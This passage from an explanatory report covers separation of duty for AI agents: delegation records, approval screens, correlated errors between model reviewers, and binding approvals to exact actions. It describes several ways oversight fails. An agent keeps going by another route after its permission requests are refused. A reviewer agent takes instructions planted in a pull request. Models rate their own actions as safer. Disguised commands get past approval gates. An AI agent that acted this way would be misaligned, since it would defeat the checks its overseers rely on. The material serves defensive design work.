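Agents that start other agents mostly produce replication. An eligible child of the Codex Assistant inherits its permissions and approval settings, so it also scores 0.764, and the parent's score does not fall however many children it starts. In OpenCode's Build setting, all four kinds of helper match the main agent's score of 0.896, including Explore, whose only job is to look through code. Gemini's helpers vary more. In settings with a shell, the Generalist matches the main agent, while the Investigator can do little beyond reading files (0.115 without Model Review) and CLI Help cannot bring about any of the listed outcomes.

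Model Review in Gemini's Yolo setting is an example of separation. It lowers the main agent's score from 0.916 to 0.468 and gives the reviewer a score of 0.450, because most outcomes now need both the main agent and the reviewer.

If a company increases the number of agents that can each pay invoices alone from one to ten, it has ten ways to pay a false invoice and no additional check. Requiring the payer and the approver to be different principals would raise Authority Separation to 2, even if the paying agent could start its own approver.

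Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they count each reviewer as a separate principal whether or not it is independent or careful. A company could account for independence by counting the distinct owners in each coalition instead of the distinct principals. Two agents owned by Ruth would then count once. This change would not account for how carefully an independent reviewer judges.

### How a gate can test for a separate party

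To apply such a rule, the gate needs a record of which agent started each agent, who owns each agent, and who authorised its current task. The simplest test is to refuse approval from any descendant of the requester, meaning the agents that the requester started, the agents that those started, and so on. For example, if agent A records an invoice, no agent that A started may approve it.

That test misses some closely related agents. Suppose Ruth starts agent A, which starts A1 to record invoices and A2 to approve them. A2 is not a descendant of A1, so its approval would pass. An approval from A, which gave A1 its task, would also pass. The gate can catch both cases by tracing each agent's delegation chain, the sequence of parties that passed on the task, back to its root, which is Ruth for all three agents.

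The root shows who authorised a task, but somebody else may control the agent that carries it out. If a scheduler starts Ruth's agent every night, the agent's chain ends at the scheduler and does not include her. Ruth may also send work to her colleague Omar's agent. The gate therefore has to compare owners as well as roots. The table shows what it should decide when A1 has recorded an invoice and another agent asks to approve it.

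| Proposed approver | Root of its task | Owner | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2, started by A | Ruth | Ruth | refuse |
| Ruth's nightly agent | the scheduler | Ruth | refuse |
| Omar's agent, on a task from Ruth | Ruth | Omar | refuse |
| Omar's agent, on a task from Omar | Omar | Omar | allow |

The gate can test whether two agents are separate parties with a single comparison. For each agent *x*, let *P*(*x*) be the set of people who authorised its current task or who own any agent in its delegation chain, with all of one person's accounts merged. The gate accepts approver *q* for a request from *r* only if *P*(*q*) and *P*(*r*) have nobody in common. The set includes the owners of intermediate agents because those agents can change the instructions they pass on. It excludes shared services such as the scheduler, because otherwise no two scheduled agents could check each other's work.

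Because of Sandhu's concern about programmers, the gate should also count any engineer who can rewrite both agents' instructions as a member of both sets. In many companies, this would put the same platform administrator in every set and rule out every approver. The company would then have to divide the administrator's access or accept that the rule does not protect against that person.

By default, the gate should treat two agents that share a credential as one party. It should refuse an approval if it has no record of who started or owns the agent, because otherwise an agent could pass the test by hiding its origin. The gate also has to keep these records after an agent has shut down, because an agent that recorded an invoice on Monday may no longer exist when the approval arrives on Thursday. The same records help determine which agents should share a spending limit.

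A strict test can leave a small company with no eligible approver. The RGL250, the bank device that required one officer from each of two teams, had a separate role for the manager who chose the officers. According to Simon and Zurko, its documentation suggested that small companies could let the same person be both manager and officer. A company in which Ruth is the only person in accounts can likewise let one of her agents check another. This would give the company some protection against an agent's mistakes but would not protect it against Ruth herself.

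### What the identity standards record

Much of the work on producing the records for this test is taking place at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Its OAuth standards let a person give a program limited access to a service without handing over a password. The program receives an access token, a digital pass that it presents with each request.

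The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020) defines how a program can exchange one token for a new one so that it can call another service. The new token can carry an "act" (actor) field, which identifies the party now acting for the user. This field can also contain earlier actors, nested one inside another. If Ruth delegates to A and A delegates to A1, the token identifies Ruth as the user, A1 as the current actor and A as a prior actor.

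The standard restricts how the gate can use this chain. Prior actors are "informational only", and a service that receives the token must not consider them in access-control decisions. A gate that follows the standard can refuse A2's approval because A1 and A2 both act for Ruth, but it cannot refuse because A appears earlier in both chains. If Omar gave the original task to Ruth's agent, which then passed it to another agent, the token would show Omar and the last agent, and Ruth's part would not affect the decision.

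The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token identifies the user but no actor. If Omar's agent approves an invoice with such a token, the record shows that Omar approved it. The agent's approval would then satisfy a rule that requires a human approver.

Several proposals from 2026 would preserve more of the chain. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six formats, which differ in how much of the chain each recipient sees (all of it, a selection or only the current actor) and in whether the actors sign their own steps or the recipient has to trust the server that issued the token. Prasad and colleagues point out that knowing only the current actor is not enough when a decision depends on the path. Their proposal gives each workflow an identifier that stays the same throughout, which might help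 a gate recognise A1 and A2 as parts of one job. But it does not define a way for one branch of a workflow to discover its siblings, so the gate would have to match the branches itself.

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a signed record of every delegation step, going back to the person who gave the original authorisation. Each record shows what the delegating agent allowed the next agent to do, which can never exceed its own permissions. The server that issues the token signs the record, and the delegating agent can sign too, so that neither can later invent or deny the step alone. The server can also pause and ask the user before an agent delegates to an agent it has not used before. This version covers only chains in a single line, not cases where two paths meet at the same agent, as they would if one checking agent received work from both Ruth and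 Omar.

Another IETF draft, on transaction tokens for agents, keeps the original user and actor unchanged as work passes between agents and updates a separate field with details of the chain. This protects the root of the chain, which matters most for comparing A1 with A2.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) has the most formal standing of the proposals, though it is more about identity than delegation. It requires each agent to have exactly one identifier, bound to a cryptographic key. When an agent acts for a user, its token must identify the agent and the user in separate fields. The language model must never have access to the agent's credentials, so a prompt injection cannot trick it into revealing them. Operators should be able to reconstruct the whole chain of a task afterwards. An IETF working group on the identity of running programs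 has adopted the work and replaced the original draft with its own version.

Giving each agent its own identifier prevents two agents from looking like one, but it doesn't show whether two identifiers belong to the same party. Kasselman and colleagues leave access policies to each organisation. When an agent obtains a token on its own behalf, the token may not identify a user, so the gate needs a separate register of owners like the one Microsoft recommends. Microsoft also advises recording the user on whose behalf an agent acted, along with an identifier that links the agent's tool call to its effects in other systems.

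All of this is still unsettled. The IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the OAuth working group's new charter of June 2026 explicitly covers agents that act for users, and that several dozen individual drafts now deal with some part of agent identity or delegation. It also notes that no standard yet defines a portable audit trail that shows which agent used whose credential, for what and through which chain. No working group has adopted Liu and colleagues' draft, which expires on 8 December 2026 unless they renew it. NIST's control on separation of duty refers only to individuals (see the previous section), and NIST has not yet published its planned guidance for agents. For now, a company that needs the test has to build its own register of parents and owners.

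### GitHub's rule for code written by an agent

GitHub, the code-hosting service, already applies a rule of this kind. Programmers propose changes to shared code through pull requests, and a project can require a certain number of approvals before anyone merges one. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, can write a pull request when somebody asks it to. The agent is then the author on record, so the person who asked would appear to be an independent reviewer.

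When counting required approvals, GitHub treats Copilot and the person who asked it for a change as one party. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a project requires approvals, "your approval of a Copilot pull request won't count toward the required number", and another reviewer must approve it. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* explains that this ensures an independent review before the merge.

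Unlike GitHub's rule, Codex's "Ask for approval" setting treats the user and the agent as separate parties, so the user who gave the agent its task can also approve its riskier actions. Chen and colleagues count the two as separate principals. Each approach suits its purpose, since Codex's setting protects users from their own agent, while GitHub's rule protects everyone else who depends on the code from a user and an agent working together.

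GitHub has since complicated its rule by letting its reviewing agent, Copilot, give approvals that count towards the required number. It announced the change on 1 September 2026 in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. The feature is off by default, but administrators can turn it on for an organisation or a single project and choose which files Copilot may approve. If somebody adds changes after Copilot has approved, GitHub cancels the approval, as it does with a human reviewer's.

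A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot cloud agent, so one Copilot product can review another's work without anyone requesting a review. GitHub did not say in either announcement whether Copilot's approval can count toward the approvals required for a pull request that Copilot wrote. Microsoft's explanation refers to human approval, but GitHub's own page specifies only "another reviewer". If Copilot's approval does count, Ruth could ask Copilot for a change, and a project that requires one approval could accept the change without a second person seeing it.

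The reviewing agent may also take instructions from the work it reviews. GitHub lets projects guide Copilot's reviews with instruction files, which Copilot reads from the branch that contains the proposed changes. This lets programmers test new instructions before adopting them, but it also lets a person or agent who writes a pull request change the reviewer's instructions in it. The author would then partly control the reviewing agent, even if it had a different owner.

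An administrator can limit this by excluding the instruction files from the files Copilot may approve. A project that relies on the rule to bring in a second person can also keep Copilot's approvals off, or turn them on and require one more approval.

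## What human and model approvers catch

A separate approver adds protection only if it has the relevant facts and doesn't repeat the requester's mistake. Omar's agent can count as a separate party and still approve a false invoice. If it sees only a supplier's name and an amount of $450, it has no grounds to refuse. If it also sees the delivery note but misreads it the same way as the agent that recorded the invoice, it will still approve.

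### The value of a second check

Suppose a company pays an invoice only if two reviewers approve it, and each reviewer misses 10% of false invoices. If their mistakes are independent, the second reviewer misses 10% of the false invoices that got past the first, so 1% get past both. If the second misses exactly the same invoices as the first, 10% get past both, the same as with one reviewer.

Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that covers the whole range. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false invoices that the two reviewers miss, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The share that both miss is

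*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

When both reviewers miss 10%, this simplifies to 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*.

| Correlation between mistakes | Share that both miss | False invoices paid, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28 |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 46 |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.4, the second reviewer still prevents more than half of the losses that a single reviewer would allow. But the company pays over four times as many false invoices as it would expect from multiplying the two miss rates.

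The formula applies to people as well as models. Two careful clerks who rely on the same forged delivery note will both approve the invoice, even if they have little else in common.

### Approval fatigue

A human approver is useful mainly because of what a person can find out. A clerk can phone the warehouse to ask whether the goods arrived, or may remember that the supplier closed last year. An instruction hidden in a vendor's note may mislead a clerk, but it can't take control of the clerk's actions as it can a model's. The risk of losing their job can also deter a clerk from misconduct. These advantages are lost if the clerk approves requests without thinking.

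Most of the evidence on what human approvers catch comes from coding agents, because they ask users for permission so often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that review can become habitual, though 97% is not an error rate, since most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

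The website Hyrax reports a test in which Anthropic's testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. A model blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic used the comparison to justify replacing most prompts with that model, so it had an interest in the result. If the figures are roughly right, adding a second, equally accurate human reviewer would still let through about 75% of dangerous commands, even if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent.

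Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the decline over a session approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But fatigue can't fully explain why people approve dangerous commands, since even fresh testers let through about five in six.

Smaller studies give some idea of why users approve prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. A gate that widens an agent's permissions after a long run of approvals could therefore be doing so because the reviewer is worn out.

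Some prompts also leave out what the reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

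A company can reduce the number of prompts, but the methods usually have drawbacks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares them. "Always allow" demands less of the user's attention but lets the agent do more without supervision. Anthropic reports that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%, but this is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly. Other products ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step.

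Plans seem to receive more attention than individual prompts. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual prompts, though this may be because they disagree with plans more often, not because they read them more carefully. A plan can also reveal that a large payment has been split into smaller ones. A clerk who approves twelve payments of $450 one at a time may never notice the total, whereas a plan shows all twelve together, $5,400 in all. This protects the company only if the agent then carries out the plan that the clerk approved.

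Refusing a request may not stop an agent. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests, but the agent carried on by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether that route respected the limit the refusals were meant to set. An approver who has refused an invoice should therefore be shown that refusal when the same agent makes a similar request.

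### Four ways to show the same request

In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of an approval prompt matters. They designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, for cases like the earlier one, where an agent tries to send an auditor raw invoice rows instead of totals, and compared it with three simpler screens.

The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. A second version added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. A third added the user's original instructions and a complete chronological log of events. The Cumulative Consent Ledger contained the same facts as the log but connected those relevant to the decision.

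Four principles guided its design:

- **Restate the user's intent.** The screen quotes the original restriction word for word, so reviewers don't have to rely on memory.
- **Bind the review to the exact action.** The tool, file and recipient come from a trusted recorder, not from the agent's own description, and the system checks again if they change after the review.
- **Compose the consequence.** A single statement combines the pending action with the earlier steps that matter. In the example, it tells the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.
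- **Keep every claim checkable.** The statement links to the events that support it, and the screen marks any missing evidence as missing.

The screen doesn't label the request as a violation. Reviewers still have to compare the consequence with the restriction and decide for themselves.

The 80 participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Twenty people used each of the four screens, and each person made 12 decisions after two practice trials, for 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests were harmless and half broke the user's restrictions.

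| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 57.1% |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 67.9% |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 76.7% |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 81.7% |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Replacing the conventional prompt with the log reduced unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points. Linking the facts reduced unsafe approvals by another 8.3 points, from 39 of 120 requests to 29. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated this second reduction at 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Because that interval includes zero, the study doesn't establish that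 the linked display prevents more unsafe approvals than the log.

The linked display saved about five seconds per decision compared with the log, but still took twice as long as the conventional prompt. Participants found both longer displays much more demanding. They also approved fewer legitimate requests with the linked display (103 of 120) than with the conventional prompt (110).

Those drawbacks matter more when violations are rare. Suppose a clerk reviews 1,000 invoices, of which ten are false, and performs like the participants who used the linked display. The clerk would approve two or three false invoices and wrongly refuse about 140 genuine ones. At the median pace, the work would take a little over nine hours, compared with four and a half with the conventional prompt. A real clerk would probably refuse less often after learning that nearly every invoice is genuine, but would then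 miss more of the false ones. The experiment couldn't measure this because its sessions lasted about 20 minutes and half the requests were unsafe.

The linked display seemed to help most in long workflows. Of the unsafe requests that came at the end of 12 steps, participants approved 13 of 60 with the linked display and 20 of 60 with the log. But when the violation depended on a connection across several steps, they approved seven of 30 with either display. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

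### When the display depends on a monitor

In the experiment, the statements about consequences were always correct. A working system needs a monitor to produce them, so Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor separately, without human reviewers. It records each tool call and tracks which files came from which. It then compares the effect of the next action with the user's restrictions and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown.

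In a test with 120 checkpoints at which the next action would break a restriction, it detected 107 violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. At 120 harmless checkpoints, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. It detected 95% of the violations visible in the action itself but only 86% of those that depended on earlier steps. Without the links between files, it detected only 60% of the violations that depended on earlier steps.

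Hossain and colleagues then used the monitor as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. Given malicious instructions, an agent based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B carried out unsafe actions in 52 of 120 runs without the gate (43.3%) and six of 120 with it (5.0%). For a second agent, based on Qwen3-8B, the number fell from 58 to seven. The gate also blocked some useful work, reducing the number of tasks completed in 120 harmless runs from 104 to 100 for the first agent and from 110 to 106 for the second.

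These results depend on complete records. When the team withheld some of the events, the monitor detected only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps. The gate also treated missing evidence as a reason to refuse, so the share of harmless tasks that the agents completed fell to 77%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a person, with a note of what is missing, instead of blocking them all. The person would then review far fewer requests, mainly those that the monitor can't decide.

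A reviewer who relies on a monitor can also repeat its mistakes. If the monitor misses the link between a file and the raw invoices, the statement on the screen will omit it, and a reviewer who trusts the statement will probably approve. The company would then have two checks that rely on the same information. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether reviewers notice a summary that is wrong or incomplete. Links to the evidence let reviewers check the summary, but reviewers may not follow them.

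### Why different models make the same mistakes

A model can review the two-hundredth invoice as carefully as the first. In Anthropic's test, its model blocked dangerous commands at the same rate throughout a session. A model can also read every line of a log far faster than a clerk can. The main argument against model approvers is that they may fail on the same cases as the models they check.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for such overlaps among more than 350 models. One dataset contained answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when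 they came from different companies and had different architectures. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to nearly all the questions they both got wrong, although they had no publicly known connection.

An approver usually has only one way to be wrong about a false invoice, which is to approve it. The more relevant measure is therefore whether two models fail on the same items, and this is what the correlation in the formula captures. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured it for nine models from seven families, which had to judge, for example, whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their mistakes was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry the same amount of information. For *k* judges with average correlation *ρ*, it is

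*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

Nine models acting as judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

The comparable figures for human annotators, 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three datasets, seem to favour people but probably understate how much their errors overlap. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer, so a mistake that most of them made would have counted as correct.

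Kohli's models decided by majority vote. Under a separation-of-duty rule, each approver can usually block a payment, so a false invoice gets through only if every approver misses it. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) measured how often every model fails on the same problem. In one set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models in his pool, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of language models predicted only 2.3%. Some problems seem to make every model fail for a common reason, which pairwise correlations don't fully capture. A company that adds a third and fourth model approver may therefore gain even less than those correlations suggest.

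### Choosing a model to check another

Josef Chen found that using an approver model from a different company only slightly reduces the correlation between errors. Among 15 models on a mixture of tasks, the average correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them. On a harder set of questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. If two reviewers each miss 10% of false invoices, replacing one with a model from another family would reduce the share that both miss from 5.8% to 5.1% using the first pair of correlations, and from 4.6% to 4.4% using the second.

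Gorbett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 15 open-weight models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from each model's internal activity whether it treated a statement as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A model from a different family may make more varied mistakes but also more of them.

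Choosing a more accurate second reviewer can catch more false invoices than choosing one from a different model family. Suppose the first reviewer misses 10% of false invoices. Under the formula, if the second also misses 10% and the correlation is 0.26, both miss 3.3%. If the second misses only 5%, both miss 2.9%, even with a correlation of 0.36. These correlations come from questions and statements, not payments, so a company would need to measure its own reviewers on invoices it already knows to be false.

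Gorbett and colleagues also devised a partial test for cases where nobody knows the right answers. The company could ask each reviewer separately whether the goods arrived and whether they failed to arrive. A reviewer who says yes to both must be wrong about one of them, and if two reviewers do this, they must share an error. But the test can't detect the more dangerous case in which both consistently say that missing goods arrived.

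Using the same model to propose and approve an action is riskier, particularly if it reviews its work in the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to assess actions such as code changes and emails. The action appeared either in a fresh conversation as material to review or as something the model had just done. The models tended to rate the same action as safer and more correct when it appeared to be their own.

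In one test, instructions hidden in program files led models to write insecure code. Models were five times more likely to approve this code when they reviewed it in the same conversation where they had written it. In another test, a model's chance of rating a working code change above a broken one fell from 99% to 89% when it wrote and rated the change in the same response. Giving the model more room to reason didn't consistently help.

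Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code made little difference. The gate can therefore avoid most of this bias by giving the proposed action and the evidence to an approver in a new conversation, even if the approver is the same model. But Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the effect in long agent workflows is less certain. A fresh conversation also won't correct facts that the model misunderstands every time.

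### A model managing a shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes one model approving another's decisions in a real business. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, run by an agent called Claudius. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts and free items. For the second phase, the companies added a manager agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and told Claudius that all financial decisions required its approval.

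After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, although both gave up all the revenue from a sale while a discount gave up only part. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable despite Cash's management. Better tools and a rule that Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them seem to have helped more.

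Some customers may have deserved refunds, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that Cash was careless. A proposed onion contract is clearer evidence of a shared mistake. An engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. Neither agent saw a problem, and Cash praised the idea and drafted terms. Cash cancelled the plan after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

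Anthropic attributes the manager's blind spots to both agents running on the same model. It also suspects that training the agents to be helpful made them act more like the customer's friends than like a business. That tendency is especially harmful in an approver, because a refusal usually disappoints whoever asked for approval.

A third agent, which designed and sold merchandise, was more successful, and Anthropic partly credits its separate role. Dividing the work let each agent concentrate on its own task, but it didn't make either one a check on the other. Claudius had no payment tool and had to go through a person to buy anything. Andon Labs has kept the hierarchy in later businesses, including a café and a shop. Fortune (2026) reports that each has a lead agent over sub-agents that handle procurement, customers and logistics.

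A company with an accounts-payable agent could give its model and human approvers different jobs. A model in a fresh conversation can compare every invoice with its order and delivery note. A person can check a smaller number by asking the warehouse or the supplier for information that neither the agent nor the approving model has. If the person only rereads the same documents, much of this advantage disappears.

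### A legal requirement for two people

European law requires two human verifiers in one narrow case. Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses a remote biometric identification system may not act on an identification unless at least two people (a model doesn't count) with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it (European Commission, *Article 14*).

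The two-verifier rule covers systems that identify people, such as software that recognises public figures in a media archive, an example from the European Commission's *Biometrics*. Statewatch's *Annex I* lists an exclusion for systems whose only purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. The rule also doesn't cover an agent that pays invoices. It has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where two verifiers would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

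The requirement doesn't yet apply, because a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules will apply to the category that includes biometric identification from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline.

The Act is fairly lenient about who counts as a separate verifier. Its introductory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both verifiers to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. Article 14 also requires that human overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but it doesn't require the two verifiers to use different evidence. If both compare the same blurred image with the same photograph, they may confirm the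 same false match.

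## From approval to execution: making sure only the approved action runs

Suppose Omar carefully checks invoice 117 and approves a $450 payment to the supplier's account. The agent makes the payment a few minutes later. If the agent can change the amount or the account in the meantime, the company may pay a stranger $4,500 while its records show that Omar approved the payment.

The gap between approval and execution was smaller when one person both approved and carried out an action. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever approved a code change on GitHub typically also held the login that merged it. An agent's own process may hold the login while a person reviews the change elsewhere, so the agent can merge without waiting for the review. A log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't help much, because it doesn't identify which version of the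 change she approved.

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Attackers traditionally exploit it by swapping a file after a program checks it but before the program uses it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes similar gaps between the steps of an AI agent's task. Its combination of rewritten prompts, monitoring and merged tools reduced the rate of these flaws from 12% to 8%, according to the review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

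European payment law is stricter about online payments. Article 5 of the EU regulation *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* requires that the payer know the amount and the payee, and that the code confirming the payment be specific to both. Changing either invalidates the code. An agent's tool call can contain many more important details, so an equivalent rule for agents has to cover the whole call.

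### Five steps from approval to execution

1. The gate fixes the exact action. It works out the value of every argument, such as the amount and the account, and stores the result where the agent can't change it.
2. The gate computes a digest of the stored action, a short fingerprint calculated from its bytes. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing $450 to $451 gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two actions with the same one.
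3. The approver sees the stored action and approves it. The approval contains the digest, a unique number and an expiry time.
4. The executor, the component that holds the credentials for the bank, recomputes the digest of the action it is about to carry out.
5. If the digests match, the executor marks the approval as used and carries out the action.

The executor runs an action only if its digest matches the approved action's digest and the approval has not expired or already been used.

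The first step takes care because two requests can mean the same thing but differ in their bytes, for example if they list the amount and the account in a different order. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built a gateway that converts each request to a standard form before computing the digest. It also rejects any argument that the tool's definition doesn't list. Every program that computes the digest has to use the same standard form. In a Microsoft toolkit they examined, three of five sample decimal numbers would have produced a different digest in a checking program written in another language. This mismatch blocks legitimate actions but doesn't let altered ones through.

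The description has to come from a trusted record and not from the agent, as on the approval screen that Hossain and colleagues designed. Otherwise the digest could protect a payment that the approver didn't mean to approve. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, attacks with a false description succeeded 54% of the time when the approver saw only the agent's description, and 3% of the time when a careful approver saw the gateway's.

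The approver may also want to correct the action before approving it. Bindschaedler and colleagues handle this by recording separate digests of the original action, the edit and the resulting action, and they allow only the resulting action to run.

These controls don't work if the agent can reach the bank without going through the executor. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding agents typically have access to the user's credentials when they run terminal commands.

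### What happens when a check is missing

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, removed individual checks from EffectMatch, a working system, and repeated the tests. The full system refused every incorrect run in the table, and the version without the check accepted them all.

| Check removed | What the system then allowed | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| The action matches the one checked | It marked an invoice as cancelled using a permit to mark it as paid | 20 of 20 |
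| Each approval works only once | It repeated an action using the same approval | 20 of 20 |
| The approval belongs to this run of the task | It accepted an approval meant for another run | 45 of 45 |
| The approval comes from the right source | It accepted an approval from an untrusted source | 20 of 20 |

These results show that each check is necessary in this design, but they don't measure how often agents would exploit a missing one. The third check matters even when the action looks right. If a supplier sends two genuine invoices for $450, an approval that specifies only the amount and the account would match either payment. Including the invoice number in the digest prevents this.

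Kodathala and colleagues found that several common agent frameworks lack some of these protections. They were able to test eight approval mechanisms to see whether each approval was tied to an exact action. Three passed, including the one in OpenAI's Agents SDK, which rejects a resumed run if its arguments have changed. A fourth resisted changes made through its normal interface but not changes to its stored data. In the other four, a later processing step or somebody with access to the paused run could change the action after it was approved.

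In five mechanisms, an agent could also reuse an approval if somebody restored an earlier saved state of the program. The approval had no unique number or expiry time, so nothing outside the saved state showed that the agent had used it. A developer can prevent this by storing used approvals separately.

According to the audit, none of the ten frameworks it examined produces a signed approval that an outsider could verify. The IETF draft *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) proposes one in which the approver would sign the exact action, and an auditor or a bank could check the signature without relying on the company that runs the agent.

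### Jing's test of a complete system

Qishuai Jing, an independent researcher, tested the whole path from request to execution in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, published in September 2026. The system divides the work among four roles:

- The planner drafts an action.
- The policy gate allows it, denies it or asks a person to approve it.
- The executor checks the approval again and carries out the action.
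- The auditor regularly reviews the ledger and reports anything unresolved.

The planner can submit an action as ordinary command text or as a structured request, which has separate fields for the operation, the file paths and other arguments. The gate can evaluate a structured request without interpreting command syntax. Each approval covers only the exact bytes that will run and can be used only once. Jing assumed that the agent was the attacker but couldn't change the gate, the policy or the ledger.

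The benchmark's 313 cases include 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions and 122 attempts to get a forbidden action past the gate by expressing it differently. Another 31 cases tamper with an approved action or misuse an approval, and 32 test whether the system still refuses unsafe actions when part of it is broken. Jing ran the benchmark on eight variants of the system, from direct execution with no gate to the full system inside an operating-system sandbox. The table gives the results for six of them.

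| Variant | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Gate that accepts only structured requests | 22.2% | 0% |
| Full system | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full system with file verification | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full system with file verification and sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The attack figures leave out five disguised commands that could never have run, so most are shares of 117 attacks. The figure for structured requests covers only 18 attacks and isn't comparable with the others.

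The sandbox produced the last large improvement, from 30.8% to 7.7%, by stopping 27 attacks that the gate had allowed. File verification had no effect on disguised attacks, because the gate had wrongly approved the actions and the bytes that ran were the approved ones.

File verification, in which the executor recomputes a file's digest just before running it, raised the share of cases of approval tampering that the system blocked from 61.3% (19 of 31) to 90.3% (28 of 31). Adding the sandbox didn't change that figure, but a company still needs both, since a digest can't correct a bad decision by the gate.

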